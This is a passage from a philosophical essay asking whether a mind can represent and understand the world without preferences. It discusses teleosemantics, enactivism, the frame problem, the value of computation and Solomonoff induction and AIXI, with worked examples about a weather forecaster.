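Neander thinks this fits better with the science of vision, which usually assumes that animals represent surface features before anything deeper. The content Millikan proposes may also be too specific, since a frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy fly with a crow next to it. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes never received information about infections or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of indicating them.

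### The hen's food call

In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a shopper has a list of what to buy, and a detective makes a list of what the shopper buys. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations both direct action, like the shopper's list, and describe the world, like the detective's. She names them after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

A hen that finds food calls its chicks. The function of the call is to bring them to the food, so it is directive, something like "come here and eat". It can only do this if there is food where the hen is, so it is also descriptive, something like "here's food". The chicks go to the hen when they hear the call, without first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and working out what to do.

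Millikan thinks states of this kind evolved before beliefs and desires. An animal can use facts and goals only in combination, so one that kept them separate would need some capacity for practical inference to put them together. Bees seem to have an inner map on which they mark where nectar is. If flying there is the only thing a bee ever does with the mark, the mark both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee to it. A state is purely descriptive if an animal can store it without having any immediate use for it. Danón notes in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees* that Millikan also recognizes intermediate cases, which both describe and direct but allow more flexible responses than the simplest states of this kind.

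Understanding needs a connected model, a large store of facts with no immediate use. On Millikan's account, such a store benefits only an animal that has goals. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple signals both describe and direct, as Millikan believes, then the core claims of teleosemantics imply that every representation does both. This more extreme conclusion would mean that a mind without directives could not describe the world.

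Even if Artiga is right about this, a directive isn't a preference. The hen's call directs the chicks to one place, and they can go there without comparing it with anywhere else.

### A function is not a preference

If functions come from natural selection, which doesn't want anything, then a trait that selection favoured has a function whether or not its present owner ranks any outcomes. So even if content requires functions, and functions are purposes, it doesn't follow that content requires somebody to want something.

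Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates the difference, though he told it for another reason. The kimu are colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this absurd, because a kimu might not recognize a snorf standing in front of it and would join a crowd of them to look at a red flag. On Neander's theory, the state represents red. But on either theory, selection favoured the state because it kept the kimu away from snorf, which no kimu has ever wanted to avoid. So even a creature that has preferences can have states whose functions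 don't match any of them.

For this reason, the monk's thoughts can still be about the world on both Neander's theory and Millikan's. He inherited his eyes and his belief-forming mechanisms from ancestors who survived partly because they saw and believed accurately. Their beliefs were useful because they wanted things, but neither theory requires the monk to keep wanting anything.

A species that had never had goals is a harder case. On Neander's theory, it could have perceptions as long as evolution selected its senses for responding to features of the world. On Millikan's theory, it could have signals like the hen's call, but evolution would not have favoured a store of pure descriptions. Evolution isn't the only source of functions, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists theories on which functions also come from learning, from competition between connections in the brain,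 or from design. A training process that kept whichever inner states made a machine's weather forecasts more accurate could in principle give those states the function of describing the weather. This leaves open whether such training would also give the machine goals.

However, learning doesn't always produce functions independently of preferences. Dretske came to think that a state's content can explain behaviour only if the state acquired its role through learning, such as learning from reward. Reward normally works in an animal because the animal likes or wants something. Functions acquired this way may therefore depend on preferences the learner once had, even if they don't depend on any it has now.

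The reply from history also only partly works for Papineau's theory. Selection fixes what a desire is for, but beliefs get their content from desires, so there must be desires first. Papineau can still allow the monk to have beliefs, because concepts such as "mountain" could have acquired their content in the monk's earlier beliefs and desires, and he could now combine them in new thoughts. Papineau already needs something like this to explain the desire for sunny weather, which cannot have the function of producing sunshine. But a being that had never had a desire would have no such concepts to combine. In 2016, Papineau proposed a more general theory, on which a state's content is the condition that ensures that the resulting behaviour fulfils the system's function. This theory treats beliefs and desires as a special case, so it doesn't require desires for every kind of content.

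The reply doesn't help success semantics in its original form. Selection plays no part in that theory, so a history of selection can't replace the missing desires.

### Sugar and survival

Enactivists hold that a mind arises from what a living thing does to keep itself alive. They think that having the right ancestors is not enough, because something must matter to the living thing now.

Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, describes a bacterium swimming towards a higher concentration of sucrose. A chemist can explain how sugar affects the cell's membrane without mentioning food. Sucrose is food only because the bacterium's metabolism uses it to sustain the bacterium. A rock in the same water is exposed to the same molecules, but they aren't food for the rock. Varela uses "environment" for the surroundings as an outside observer would describe them, and "world" for the surroundings as they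 matter to the organism.

A cell has a world in this sense because it is autopoietic, or self-producing. Its chemical processes make the components that carry them out, including the membrane that holds the cell together. In 1974, Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated a minimal autopoietic system on a grid. Catalysts turned raw material into links, the links formed chains, and sometimes a chain closed into a loop that the catalysts couldn't cross. When part of the loop decayed, the process could repair it.

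Thompson (2011) agrees that sucrose is food for bacteria and that more of it is better for them than less, but thinks self-production alone can't explain why. Following Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thompson adds adaptivity, a creature's ability to monitor and regulate itself in response to conditions it registers as improving or deteriorating. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for how a creature deals with its surroundings in terms of what they mean for it. They apply this idea to minds in general. According to *Could all life be sentient?* (2025), explaining mental phenomena requires the same concepts of agency, sense-making and value as explaining life.

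If all content starts with adaptivity, then it starts with something very like an evaluative ranking, because an adaptive organism registers some conditions as better and others as worse. The organism does this in the present, so pointing out that a function may come from the past doesn't answer the argument.

But the sugar example doesn't show that a state can be *about* sucrose, or about a mountain, only if its owner has a stake in the matter. It shows only that nothing is food unless something can eat it, because "food" describes a relation between a substance and something that eats it. Varela's account also does little to explain error. A bacterium that swims towards a harmless substance resembling sugar has wasted its effort, but we would still need a theory of content to determine whether it took the substance for sugar.

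The argument doesn't rule out the monk either. He is alive, and his body regulates its temperature and blood sugar whether or not he cares. Enactivists could say that this gives his thoughts meaning, or that he was never really indifferent. They are likely to say the second, since they see no sharp boundary between life and mind. The argument is a bigger problem for a forecasting machine, because on the enactive view nothing is good or bad for a machine that doesn't maintain itself, even if its hardware can wear out.

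### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar demand, but about caring rather than survival. In his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language*, he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) reconstructs the argument and applies it to language models.

Haugeland described four ways in which making sense of something depends on a larger whole. A chess move makes sense only given the position on the board. To understand "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader must know what people do with wet coats. In a detective story, the importance of a remark may depend on how the plot turns out. Lemelin concedes that language models now handle all three well, and reports that ChatGPT readily identifies the raincoat as the wet thing. The fourth whole is the reader's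 own life. Haugeland thought that only a being that cares about who it is can care about guilt, folly or self-respect, and that only such a being can read. Lancaster University's teaching page *The Prospects for AI* gives the example of translating an account of an embarrassing incident into German, which requires understanding why the incident was embarrassing.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) objects to a version of this argument in Haugeland's later book, on the grounds that Haugeland hasn't shown that a system must simulate a person's involvement with their own self-image to understand it. The paper adds that even if the system must, it could run the simulation without having a self-image to protect. This seems right about translation. A translator who has never been embarrassed could have a very good model of what embarrasses people, and use it to choose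 the right German words.

Lemelin would answer that this treats caring as optional. In Lemelin's view, the other abilities amount to understanding only if the thinker cares. No amount of success with raincoats or detective stories would count against this view, which makes it hard to refute but also hard to support.

Lemelin's better example is a biologist studying cell division, who has to look closely at what is under the microscope and respect the discipline's norms about what is possible. Someone who didn't care about getting it right could impose any boundaries they liked on what they saw. This example is closer to the problem of content because it concerns what makes a mistake a mistake. Teleosemantics offers a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on caring, but Haugeland could say that a standard means nothing to a system that doesn't hold itself to it. Appealing to a history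 of selection wouldn't answer him, just as it wouldn't answer the enactivists, because he requires the thinker to care now.

Haugeland requires more than preferences. A chess program can rank every legal move and still not care who it is, so giving a machine a utility function wouldn't satisfy him. He also requires more than a connected model, since a model of cell division could be accurate even if its owner didn't care about cells or about being a good biologist.

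### Content without purpose

In a 1981 book, before he turned to functions, Dretske based content mainly on information. A state carries the information that it is raining if, given the state, it must be raining. Carrying information doesn't require a purpose, but information in this sense can't be false, so the fox problem comes back.

Fodor's proposed solution is that a state represents the cause on which its other causes depend. Foxes can put Joan in the cat state only because cats do, so if cats stopped causing it, foxes would stop too. But if Joan got better glasses and foxes no longer fooled her, cats would still cause it, so the state represents cats. This asymmetric dependence doesn't require any function, selection history or desire.

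Fodor was content to say that frogs snap at small dark things, since flies and pellets trigger the signal in the same way and neither link depends on the other. Critics ask why foxes' effect on Joan depends on cats' effect on her. The natural explanation is that she uses the state to keep track of cats, and this brings purpose back in. Fodor answered that the dependence fixes the content, whatever explains the dependence. Causal theories also have trouble with forecasts, because this afternoon's rain can't have caused a forecaster's credence this morning. Millikan similarly remarks that no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. A causal theorist has to say that such thoughts are built from concepts that got their content in some other way, perhaps from earlier rain.

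According to structural theories, a model represents something by sharing its structure. The lines on a street map, for example, are arranged like the streets. Similarly, the parts of a weather model might depend on one another as moisture, temperature and pressure do, and this likeness would exist even if nobody wanted to know the weather. If understanding is having a connected model, this is the most natural theory of what gives the model its content.

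Robert Cummins developed a theory of this kind in *Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (1996). Millikan's *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (2021) describes the book as an attempt to explain what error is, and as a challenge to both causal theories and theories based on use. The main difficulty is that a representation can resemble many things. A plain grid of lines matches the streets of many towns, as well as a wire fence. Cummins therefore distinguishes what a representation depicts from its target, the thing to which the system applies it. Using a map of Lyon in Turin is a mistake, even if the map is perfect. For Cummins, the target depends on the function of the mechanism that uses the map, so purpose helps determine what counts as an error but not what the map depicts. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory combines the two ideas from the start, requiring both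 inner states that correspond to the world and outcomes that evolution, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilized.

Theories that don't appeal to functions have an advantage in a case that Donald Davidson invented in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by pure chance, rearranges its molecules into an exact copy of Davidson, who is destroyed at the same moment. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to work on an article. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on standard teleological theories his states have no functions and he has no thoughts. Many philosophers find this impossible to believe. Defenders of teleological theories reply that they are investigating what thoughts really are, just as one might investigate water and find that it is H2O, so our first reaction to a strange case counts for little. On Shea's theory, Swampman's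 states could acquire functions once they had helped him survive for a while.

Swampman seems to want things, so his case doesn't show whether thoughts require preferences. Suppose the lightning instead copies the Zen monk while he is gazing at Everest. The copy has no history and no preferences. On Fodor's theory, he is thinking about Everest, because his state would depend on the mountain just as the monk's does. An enactivist could say he has a world, because he is alive and regulates himself. On Millikan's and Neander's theories, he has no thoughts, at least to begin with. But the original monk was just as indifferent and did have thoughts on those theories, so the copy has none because he lacks a history, not because he lacks preferences.

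## Can a mind decide what to think about without ranking its options?

Suppose the Zen monk's thoughts really are about Everest. His belief that Everest stands across the valley implies infinitely many other claims, such as that something stands there, or that either Everest or another mountain stands there. No finite mind can draw all these inferences, so it has to select what to attend to, work out and remember. If selecting means picking whatever seems most worth thinking about, a mind needs a ranking of its own mental actions before it can think at all, even if it has no preferences about the outside world, such as whether it rains.

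This is the best practical argument that understanding depends on preference. It doesn't rely on a definition of belief or a theory of content, so someone who grants the monk his beliefs still has to answer it. Its weak point is the step from selecting to ranking. Strawson's machine selects circles by letting them drop through round holes, without ranking circles above squares.

### Three robots and a bomb

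In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains the problem of selection with a story about robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along.

The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as it is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. Their next robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until its bomb explodes too.

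R2D1 can tell which implications are irrelevant only by examining them, but it needed to avoid considering them at all. Philosophers call this the frame problem, borrowing the name from a narrower puzzle that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found in logic-based AI. Wheeler's (2008) *Cognition in Context* describes it as the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system can be sensitive to what is relevant in its context. Dennett stresses the time limit, since a creature that needed a million years to solve each problem wouldn't be intelligent. People make midnight snacks quickly, and although they rely on the fact that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, they never stop to consider it.

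Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) reports that Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars see no convincing case that the frame problem is insoluble, since there are ways to find one item in a very large collection without checking every item in order. The post correctly objects that the collection of implications is infinite, but a mind doesn't have to generate all of them before it starts looking.

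The story is weaker evidence for the practical argument than it first appears, because all three robots have a goal. R1D1 fails even though it ranks saving the battery above losing it. So an ultimate ranking isn't enough to make a mind think about the right things. The mind also needs a way to get from its goal to the relevant facts in time to act.

### Emotions as guides to relevance

Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions partly determine what human beings think about. Logic determines which inferences are valid, but not which of the infinitely many valid ones are worth drawing. De Sousa argued that emotions fill this gap by making some things salient, raising some questions and favouring some lines of inference. In his view, they temporarily limit what the mind takes into account. He compared this to perception, which is quick partly because it ignores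 much of what we know. For example, one line in an optical illusion still looks longer than its neighbour after we have measured both and found them equal.

A walker frightened by a twig snapping at night will think about footsteps and escape routes, and won't consider how many leaves are on the path. On de Sousa's view, R2D1 might have done better with some fear of the bomb. If emotion were the only way to select what to think about, and it always involved caring how things turn out, a mind without preferences could never think usefully.

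But the fear helps by keeping the leaves from coming to mind at all, not by ranking the footsteps above them. It works more like a filter than a comparison, and a filter need not be an emotion. In humans the filter and the emotion are hard to separate, since fear also presents something as bad, which on the evaluative view of desire is close to wanting to avoid it. De Sousa's proposal therefore gives good reason to expect a person without emotions to think badly, but less reason to expect this of a mind with another kind of filter.

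### What a computation is worth

Decision theory offers a more exact way to choose thoughts. Around 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed rational metareasoning, which treats each step of thinking as an action with costs and benefits. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) puts their idea, a system should choose computations to maximize the rewards of the decisions they lead to, minus the costs of the computations. If the system acts immediately after a computation c, its value is:

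VOC(c) = E[max EU after c] − max EU now − cost(c)

Here "max EU" is the expected utility of the best available action, and E[ ] is an average over the possible results of the computation. The full version also counts any later computations that c makes possible. The system should keep thinking while some computation has positive value, then act.

Suppose the umbrella system has a credence of 0.5 in rain, and could check a barometer that is right 80 percent of the time, whatever the weather. (This is an observation, but the formula is the same for computations.) With ordinary utilities, taking the umbrella and leaving it both have an expected utility of 5. If the barometer points to rain, the credence rises to 0.8, and the system should take the umbrella, for a utility of 5. If it points to dry weather, the credence falls to 0.2, and the system should leave the umbrella, for an expected utility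 of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The two readings are equally likely, so the expected utility with the barometer is 6.5. Checking it therefore gains 1.5, minus any utility lost by checking.

If every outcome has a utility of 5, the gain is 5 − 5 = 0, as it was for a perfect forecast. The same holds for any computation, because under universal indifference every action has the same expected utility k whatever the system learns, so the gain is always k − k = 0. Later computations add nothing either, since their gains are also zero.

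An indifferent mind has no reason to avoid thinking, even though thinking takes time and energy and brings it no benefit, because it is also indifferent to wasting time and energy. It ranks thinking and stopping equally, so it has no reason to start or to stop. A mind with no ranking doesn't compare the two at all, so it doesn't even rank them as equal.

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that looking at free evidence never lowers a person's expected utility, provided they update on it properly and then choose the best action. Looking raises their expected utility if some possible result would lead them to a better choice. The proof is that the person could always ignore the evidence and act as they had planned, so being able to use it can't make them worse off. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves the corresponding result for computations. Good's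 theorem holds for an indifferent mind, but only because free evidence can't change that mind's expected utility.

According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), Russell and Wefald recognized that metareasoning cannot tractably find the best sequence of computations. Estimating the value of a thought is another thought, and it takes time. If a mind had to rank every mental action before performing it, it would first have to rank the act of ranking, and it would never begin. Every finite mind, even one with very strong preferences, must therefore do some thinking without ranking it first.

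This limits what the practical argument can prove, because ranking can't be a precondition of every thought. Ranking may still improve thinking a good deal. The same paper reports that programs using one-step estimates of value have outperformed programs with no metareasoning.

### Accuracy instead of utility

A mind might also rank its thoughts by epistemic value. One common measure of accuracy is squared error. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and square the distance between the credence and the truth. For a credence of p, the error is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it doesn't. The error the system should expect is therefore:

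p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

At a credence of 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Checking the barometer will move the credence to either 0.8 or 0.2, and in both cases the expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Checking therefore reduces the expected squared error by 0.09, although it has no value to a system that gives every outcome the same utility.

| Measure | Before the barometer | After the barometer (average) | Improvement |
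|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utilities | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Equal utilities | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Expected squared error | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

This is consistent with Good's theorem, which measures evidence by its effect on a decision, because the only "decision" here is which credence to have. Tuisov proves an exact version of this for another measure, logarithmic loss, which penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a system's only output is a probability forecast scored this way, the one-step value of a computation equals the information it is expected to provide, which is about 0.28 bits for the barometer. So a forecaster can use Russell and Wefald's method without assigning any utility to the weather.

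Accuracy doesn't determine which questions matter. In a household version of Tuisov's example, a coin under the sofa is equally likely to be heads or tails, and you think there is a 10 percent chance that the gas is leaking. A wrong guess about the coin means a loss of 0.02, and a wrong guess about the gas means a loss of 1. A mind that sought only information would look at the coin, because that provides 1 bit and checking the gas provides about 0.47. But looking at the coin reduces the expected loss by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, while checking the gas reduces it by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, ten times as much.

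Such a mind could also make R1D1's mistake, since the theorem about the wagon's wheels is true and proving it makes the robot's beliefs more accurate. One better measure is the total error across many questions. A barometer reading improves forecasts of rain, wind and fog together, while a count of the puddles outside improves very little. The facts that reduce the total most are therefore those that bear on many others, which a connected model needs. But someone still has to decide which questions go into the total and how much each one counts.

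### Is that already a ranking?

A system could list its instruments by how much each would reduce its expected error without regarding the top of the list as better, just as an atlas lists mountains by height. Whether the list is an evaluative ranking depends on how the system uses it.

Suppose someone moves the barometer, and the system looks for it, asks a neighbour when it can't find it, and gives up some accuracy about fog to gain more about rain. It would be hard to deny that this system prefers accuracy, and if it wants accuracy for its own sake, it has an ultimate ranking. There is much less reason to credit a preference to a routine that calculates the numbers, reads whichever instrument comes top, and halts if that instrument is missing. An economist who equates preference with choice would say that both systems have one, and many real systems would fall somewhere between the two.

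Even the first system need not prefer one kind of weather to another. Its expected error after the reading is 0.16 whether the barometer points to rain or to sunshine, so neither reading is better for it. The system ranks states of its own mind, but a mind can do that without having preferences about what happens outside it. For many purposes, the distinction between these two kinds of preference is the one that matters.

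However, the separation is secure only if thinking is all the system can do. *Learning to select computations* and Tuisov both build this into their definitions by considering only computations that don't affect the outside world. If the system could seed clouds, it could make rain certain, which would raise its credence in rain to 1 and reduce its expected error to 0. It would still have no preference between certain rain and certain drought, but it would now rank both above uncertain weather.

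### Rules and outside questioners

A fixed procedure can order thoughts without any preference among them, for example by taking questions alphabetically or in the order they arrived. Those orders are not very intelligent, but some fixed rules do much better. A program that searches a map for a short route may use a rule called A*. For each junction, it adds the distance already travelled, g, to an estimate of the distance left, h, and explores the junction with the lowest total first. A weighted version uses g + wh, where w is a fixed number.

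Tuisov shows that, under some fairly strong assumptions, a system that estimated the value of each computation would choose this same order. The program must already have one complete route, each step must add the same amount to a route's length, and the errors in the estimates must all follow the same pattern. When these assumptions hold, the program gets the same order as a ranking by value just by adding two numbers. The choice of w reflects the programmer's purposes, since a high w suits someone who wants any route soon and doesn't much mind how long it is. As with the frog's signal, the procedure can have a function without the system having a preference.

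Fixed rules tend to go wrong when circumstances change. Dennett mentions the *Sphex* wasp, which can repeat its routine for checking its burrow until it is exhausted. Learning can produce more flexible rules. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models have no built-in estimate of how much computation a task requires. Its method first trains a model to predict how much computation a problem will take and to decide whether to attempt it, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to divide a limited amount of computation among several problems. The model learns a way to allocate its thinking, but whether it also *prefers* one allocation to another is a separate question.

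The order can also come from outside. A forecaster that only answers other people's questions doesn't have to decide which questions are worth asking. Outside control can extend to the reasoning itself. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking in AI models as a failure to stop when more computation is no longer worthwhile. It uses a separate controller to allocate computation, so the reasoning model doesn't need to rank its own next steps.

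One objection is that this only moves the ranking from the reasoner to the controller, and the two together still weigh benefits against drawbacks. Some critics of AI predictors similarly argue that whatever directs a predictor's attention must itself seek goals. This is a good objection to claims about the combined system. But if a person asks the questions and decides when the answer is good enough, the person does the ranking, not the reasoner.

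Outside help has to be good, though. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested AI agents that reason explicitly about what work to do next, using three frontier models and four benchmarks. At the main budget settings, these agents did better than agents under direct control in every matched comparison, and they often kept improving with more computation where the others levelled off. Longer tasks require more decisions about how to pursue them, and a questioner who only sets the topic makes just the first of these.

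### Does wondering require wanting to know?

Much human inquiry obviously serves our wants. Friedman (2024), in *inquiry in epistemology*, gives the example of an ordinary morning in which you check the time, look in another cupboard for tea and ask yourself whether you have time for a run. But people sometimes seem to wonder about things they don't care about.

In 2013, Friedman argued that wondering isn't a desire to know. You might wonder what is in a box while knowing that finding out would kill you. You might also wonder what caused the Big Bang without the concepts to think of any possible answers, so it is hard to see how you could have a desire about one of them.

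Drucker (2022), in *Wondering on and with Purpose*, adds the case of someone who has misplaced their phone and passes the time by wondering where the word "power" comes from. The "-er" looks Germanic to them, but then they remember the French "pouvoir". They don't care at all what the answer is, and any other question would have served as well. Drucker holds that wondering about a question means considering enough of its possible answers, as answers to it, guided by mechanisms whose function is to improve one's beliefs about them. Drucker compares this to the way certain mechanisms make a runner's gait save energy, even if the runner doesn't want to save energy or think about it.

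The person without a phone is a useful model of how a mind could think in an orderly way without wanting the result. But that person still wants to pass the time, so the example shows at most that someone can wonder without wanting to know the answer, not that someone can wonder without wanting anything.

Teague (2024), in *Wondering and Epistemic Desires*, thinks that even this person has a weaker desire, to improve their grasp of the question. Why else would they compare "power" with "pouvoir"? Teague allows that such a desire can guide people who are unaware of it or lack a concept of knowledge. Teague admits that the dispute with Drucker could then seem merely verbal, since Teague might use "desire" for what Drucker calls a guiding mechanism. If any state with the function of improving beliefs is a desire, then wondering requires desire, but we learn little about whether it requires caring.

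They disagree more substantially about Teague's story in which a friend slips nanotechnology into your drink, and a voice in your head begins to ask what justice is, propose answers and refute them. You consider many answers, and a mechanism designed to improve your beliefs guides the process, so you seem to meet Drucker's conditions. Yet you are putting up with a lecture rather than wondering about justice. Teague thinks you lack a desire to understand, which would lead you to come up with answers yourself and relate them to other things you know. Alternatively, the problem may be that the guidance comes from outside your own mind. If your own mechanisms had generated the same answers from your own beliefs, the process would look much more like wondering, and it isn't obvious that we would have to add a desire.

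Deigan's *Wondering as Appetitive Desire* defends a closer link, on which wondering is something like a craving. You can crave what you would on balance prefer not to have, which accounts for the deadly box. People also induce cravings for convenience, such as by looking through the fridge until they fancy a yogurt, and the person without a phone may have done the same with a question. Part of Deigan's evidence is grammatical. We can be wondering or craving right now, but we can't do either slowly or deliberately. Deigan treats considering the possible answers to a question as a different activity, because we *can* do that deliberately. So if Deigan is right, an indifferent mind couldn't wonder about the weather, but it might still consider whether it will rain, and considering is what it needs to build a model.

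### Thoughts that nobody directs

Thoughts often come without anyone choosing them. A person in the shower may think about the soap, then a holiday, then an unpaid bill. If such thoughts come without any ranking, and some are useful, perhaps a mind could do all its thinking this way.

Philosophers and psychologists have often described mind-wandering as passive and unguided. Drucker contrasts it with wondering, because thoughts that merely cross the mind needn't be tested for truth. But in *How We Think*, Junker (2025) argues that mind-wandering advances our goals because mental mechanisms monitor, evaluate and regulate what comes up, and concludes that it is an actively guided form of learning. If so, the unpaid bill came to mind because it mattered.

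Mind-wandering is therefore good evidence that thinking doesn't need *deliberate* ranking, but it is poor evidence that thinking needs no evaluation at all, because people whose minds wander have plenty of concerns that their thoughts can turn to. Some neurological patients who lose their motivation report that their spontaneous thoughts stop too, which also suggests that motivation and spontaneous thought are connected in humans. None of this shows that the evaluation inside these mechanisms must be an ultimate ranking held by the person, since it might be another filter that serves a function without reflecting a preference.

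### Having understanding and seeking it

Understanding is a state, whereas inquiry is an activity that can lead to it. A sleeping car mechanic still understands engines without choosing anything to think about. The practical argument is mainly about inquiry, and even when inquiring, people don't always lack the knowledge they seek. Friedman has argued that people ought not to keep wondering about a question once they know the answer. Archer, in *Wondering about What You Know*, rejects this rule and argues that wondering can do things other than take us from ignorance to knowledge.

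A mind can also gain knowledge without seeking it, as the pill shows. Teague is less sure that it can gain understanding this way. A tired student may accept each of a teacher's answers but do little to connect them with anything else. Similarly, if a friend finds your lost phone, you have the phone but don't know where it was. But your friend could tell you, and a teacher or a training process could supply the connections along with the answers. A mind could therefore have a connected model without having built it out of curiosity, though if it never looks for connections, it depends heavily on whoever supplies them.

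Having a model also involves some selection, because its holder must be able to use it to answer what-if questions in a reasonable time. If someone asks the mechanic what will happen if the fan belt snaps, the mechanic must find a few relevant facts among thousands. The frame problem therefore arises again, but in a milder form, because the question specifies what the facts must be relevant to. In a connected model, each thing is linked to the things that depend on it. To work out what will happen if the wagon moves, a system can start at the wagon and follow the links to whatever is resting on it, including the battery and the bomb. No link leads to the colour of the walls, so the system never has to list it as something to ignore. Given a question and a good model, the system can find the relevant facts without caring about the battery.

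This works less well for the weather, where nearly everything slightly affects everything else, so the system must leave out most of the links. It could drop any whose effect on the answer falls below a fixed threshold, or follow those it expects to be most informative about the answer. Either way, the question still determines what is relevant, and someone else can supply the question. An indifferent mind that had to find its own questions would do much worse. No question would seem more worth asking than another, so it would have to choose by a rule or by chance, and it might well spend hours on something as trivial as the wagon's wheels.

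## Do formal theories of intelligence separate knowing from wanting?

An indifferent mind has trouble choosing what to think about because it can't think about everything. Some mathematical theories of intelligence remove this limit by assuming a computer with unlimited time and memory. That leaves the simpler question of whether learning about the world requires wanting anything from it.

### Predicting with every program at once

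In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out a general method for predicting the next item in any sequence of observations. Rathmanner and Hutter explain it in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s, such as a weather record with a 1 for each rainy day. Then take every computer program whose output begins with that string, and give each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The universal probability of a string x is the sum of these weights:

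M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The credence in rain tomorrow is the share of this weight that belongs to programs whose next output is a 1.

Suppose rainy and dry days have alternated for thirty days, starting with rain. A 10-bit program might print this pattern forever, while a 15-bit program might print it for thirty days and then print only dry days. (These lengths are invented.) The shorter program has 2^5 = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so if these were the only two programs, the credence in rain tomorrow would be 32/33, or about 0.97. A dry day tomorrow would rule out the shorter program.

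The weights follow from counting and don't require a preference for simplicity. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, your chance of writing one particular 10-bit program is 2^(−10), and shorter programs are more likely to turn up. M(x) is therefore the probability that a universal computer, fed with random bits, will print something that begins with x.

Solomonoff also proved a limit on the method's errors. Suppose some computable rule μ gives the true probability of each observation, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. If M_t and μ_t are the probabilities that the method and the true rule give to the observation at step t, then:

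Σ E[(M_t − μ_t)²] < K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant

The sum covers infinitely many steps, and E[ ] is an average over the sequences that the true rule could produce. The total squared error is therefore finite on average, and its upper limit grows with the complexity of the world. If the shortest program for the weather had 1,000 bits, the limit would be about 693 plus the constant. Ignoring the constant, the expected number of predictions that are wrong by 0.1 or more would be at most 69,300, since each adds at least 0.01 to the total.

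Neither formula contains a reward, a utility or an action. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) accordingly calls Solomonoff's scheme a universal, though incomputable, solution to all *passive* prediction problems. Rathmanner and Hutter think prediction matters because science is a tool for agents that want to maximize some utility, but the limit on errors also holds for a predictor that serves no such agent.

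Solomonoff induction is a better example of predicting what will happen than of understanding why. It can predict well without ever identifying the right program. It weights programs only by their length and output, so two programs of the same length that print the same weather get the same weight, even if one calculates rain from air pressure and the other from the phase of the moon. Those two programs would disagree about what would have happened if the pressure had been higher.

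### Adding actions and rewards

A predictor needs values to choose a single verdict, but not to report probabilities. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, a patient has a 10 percent chance of having cancer, based on a test. Missing a cancer counts as a loss of 1, and a false alarm as a loss of 0.01. Predicting cancer has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, while predicting no cancer has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. With these losses, the better verdict is "cancer", even though the patient is probably healthy.

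AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, adds values on a larger scale. Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* presents it as a union of two older theories: decision theory, which suited active agents in known environments, and Solomonoff induction, which suited passive prediction in unknown ones.

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) sets out what the union requires. The predictor now gives the probability of a series of observations *given* a series of actions, so it can answer questions such as what would happen if the agent opened the left-hand door. Each observation comes with a number, the reward. A maximization step then finds the best policy, or rule for choosing actions:

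AIXI's policy = the π that maximizes Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum covers every computable environment μ, and V(μ, π) is the expected total reward of policy π in that environment. As observations come in, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that fit them.

The equation for AIXI's predictor doesn't contain the maximization step, so deleting that step leaves the predictor intact. It will still forecast rewards, because they are part of what it observes, but nothing will compare actions, so there is no ranking. Setting every reward to the same number instead produces universal indifference, because all policies tie. AIXI then chooses among them by whatever tie-breaking rule its designer gave it, and the predictor keeps learning from the results.

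One can also keep the predictor and change the goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how to replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function from a very general class. This fits the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

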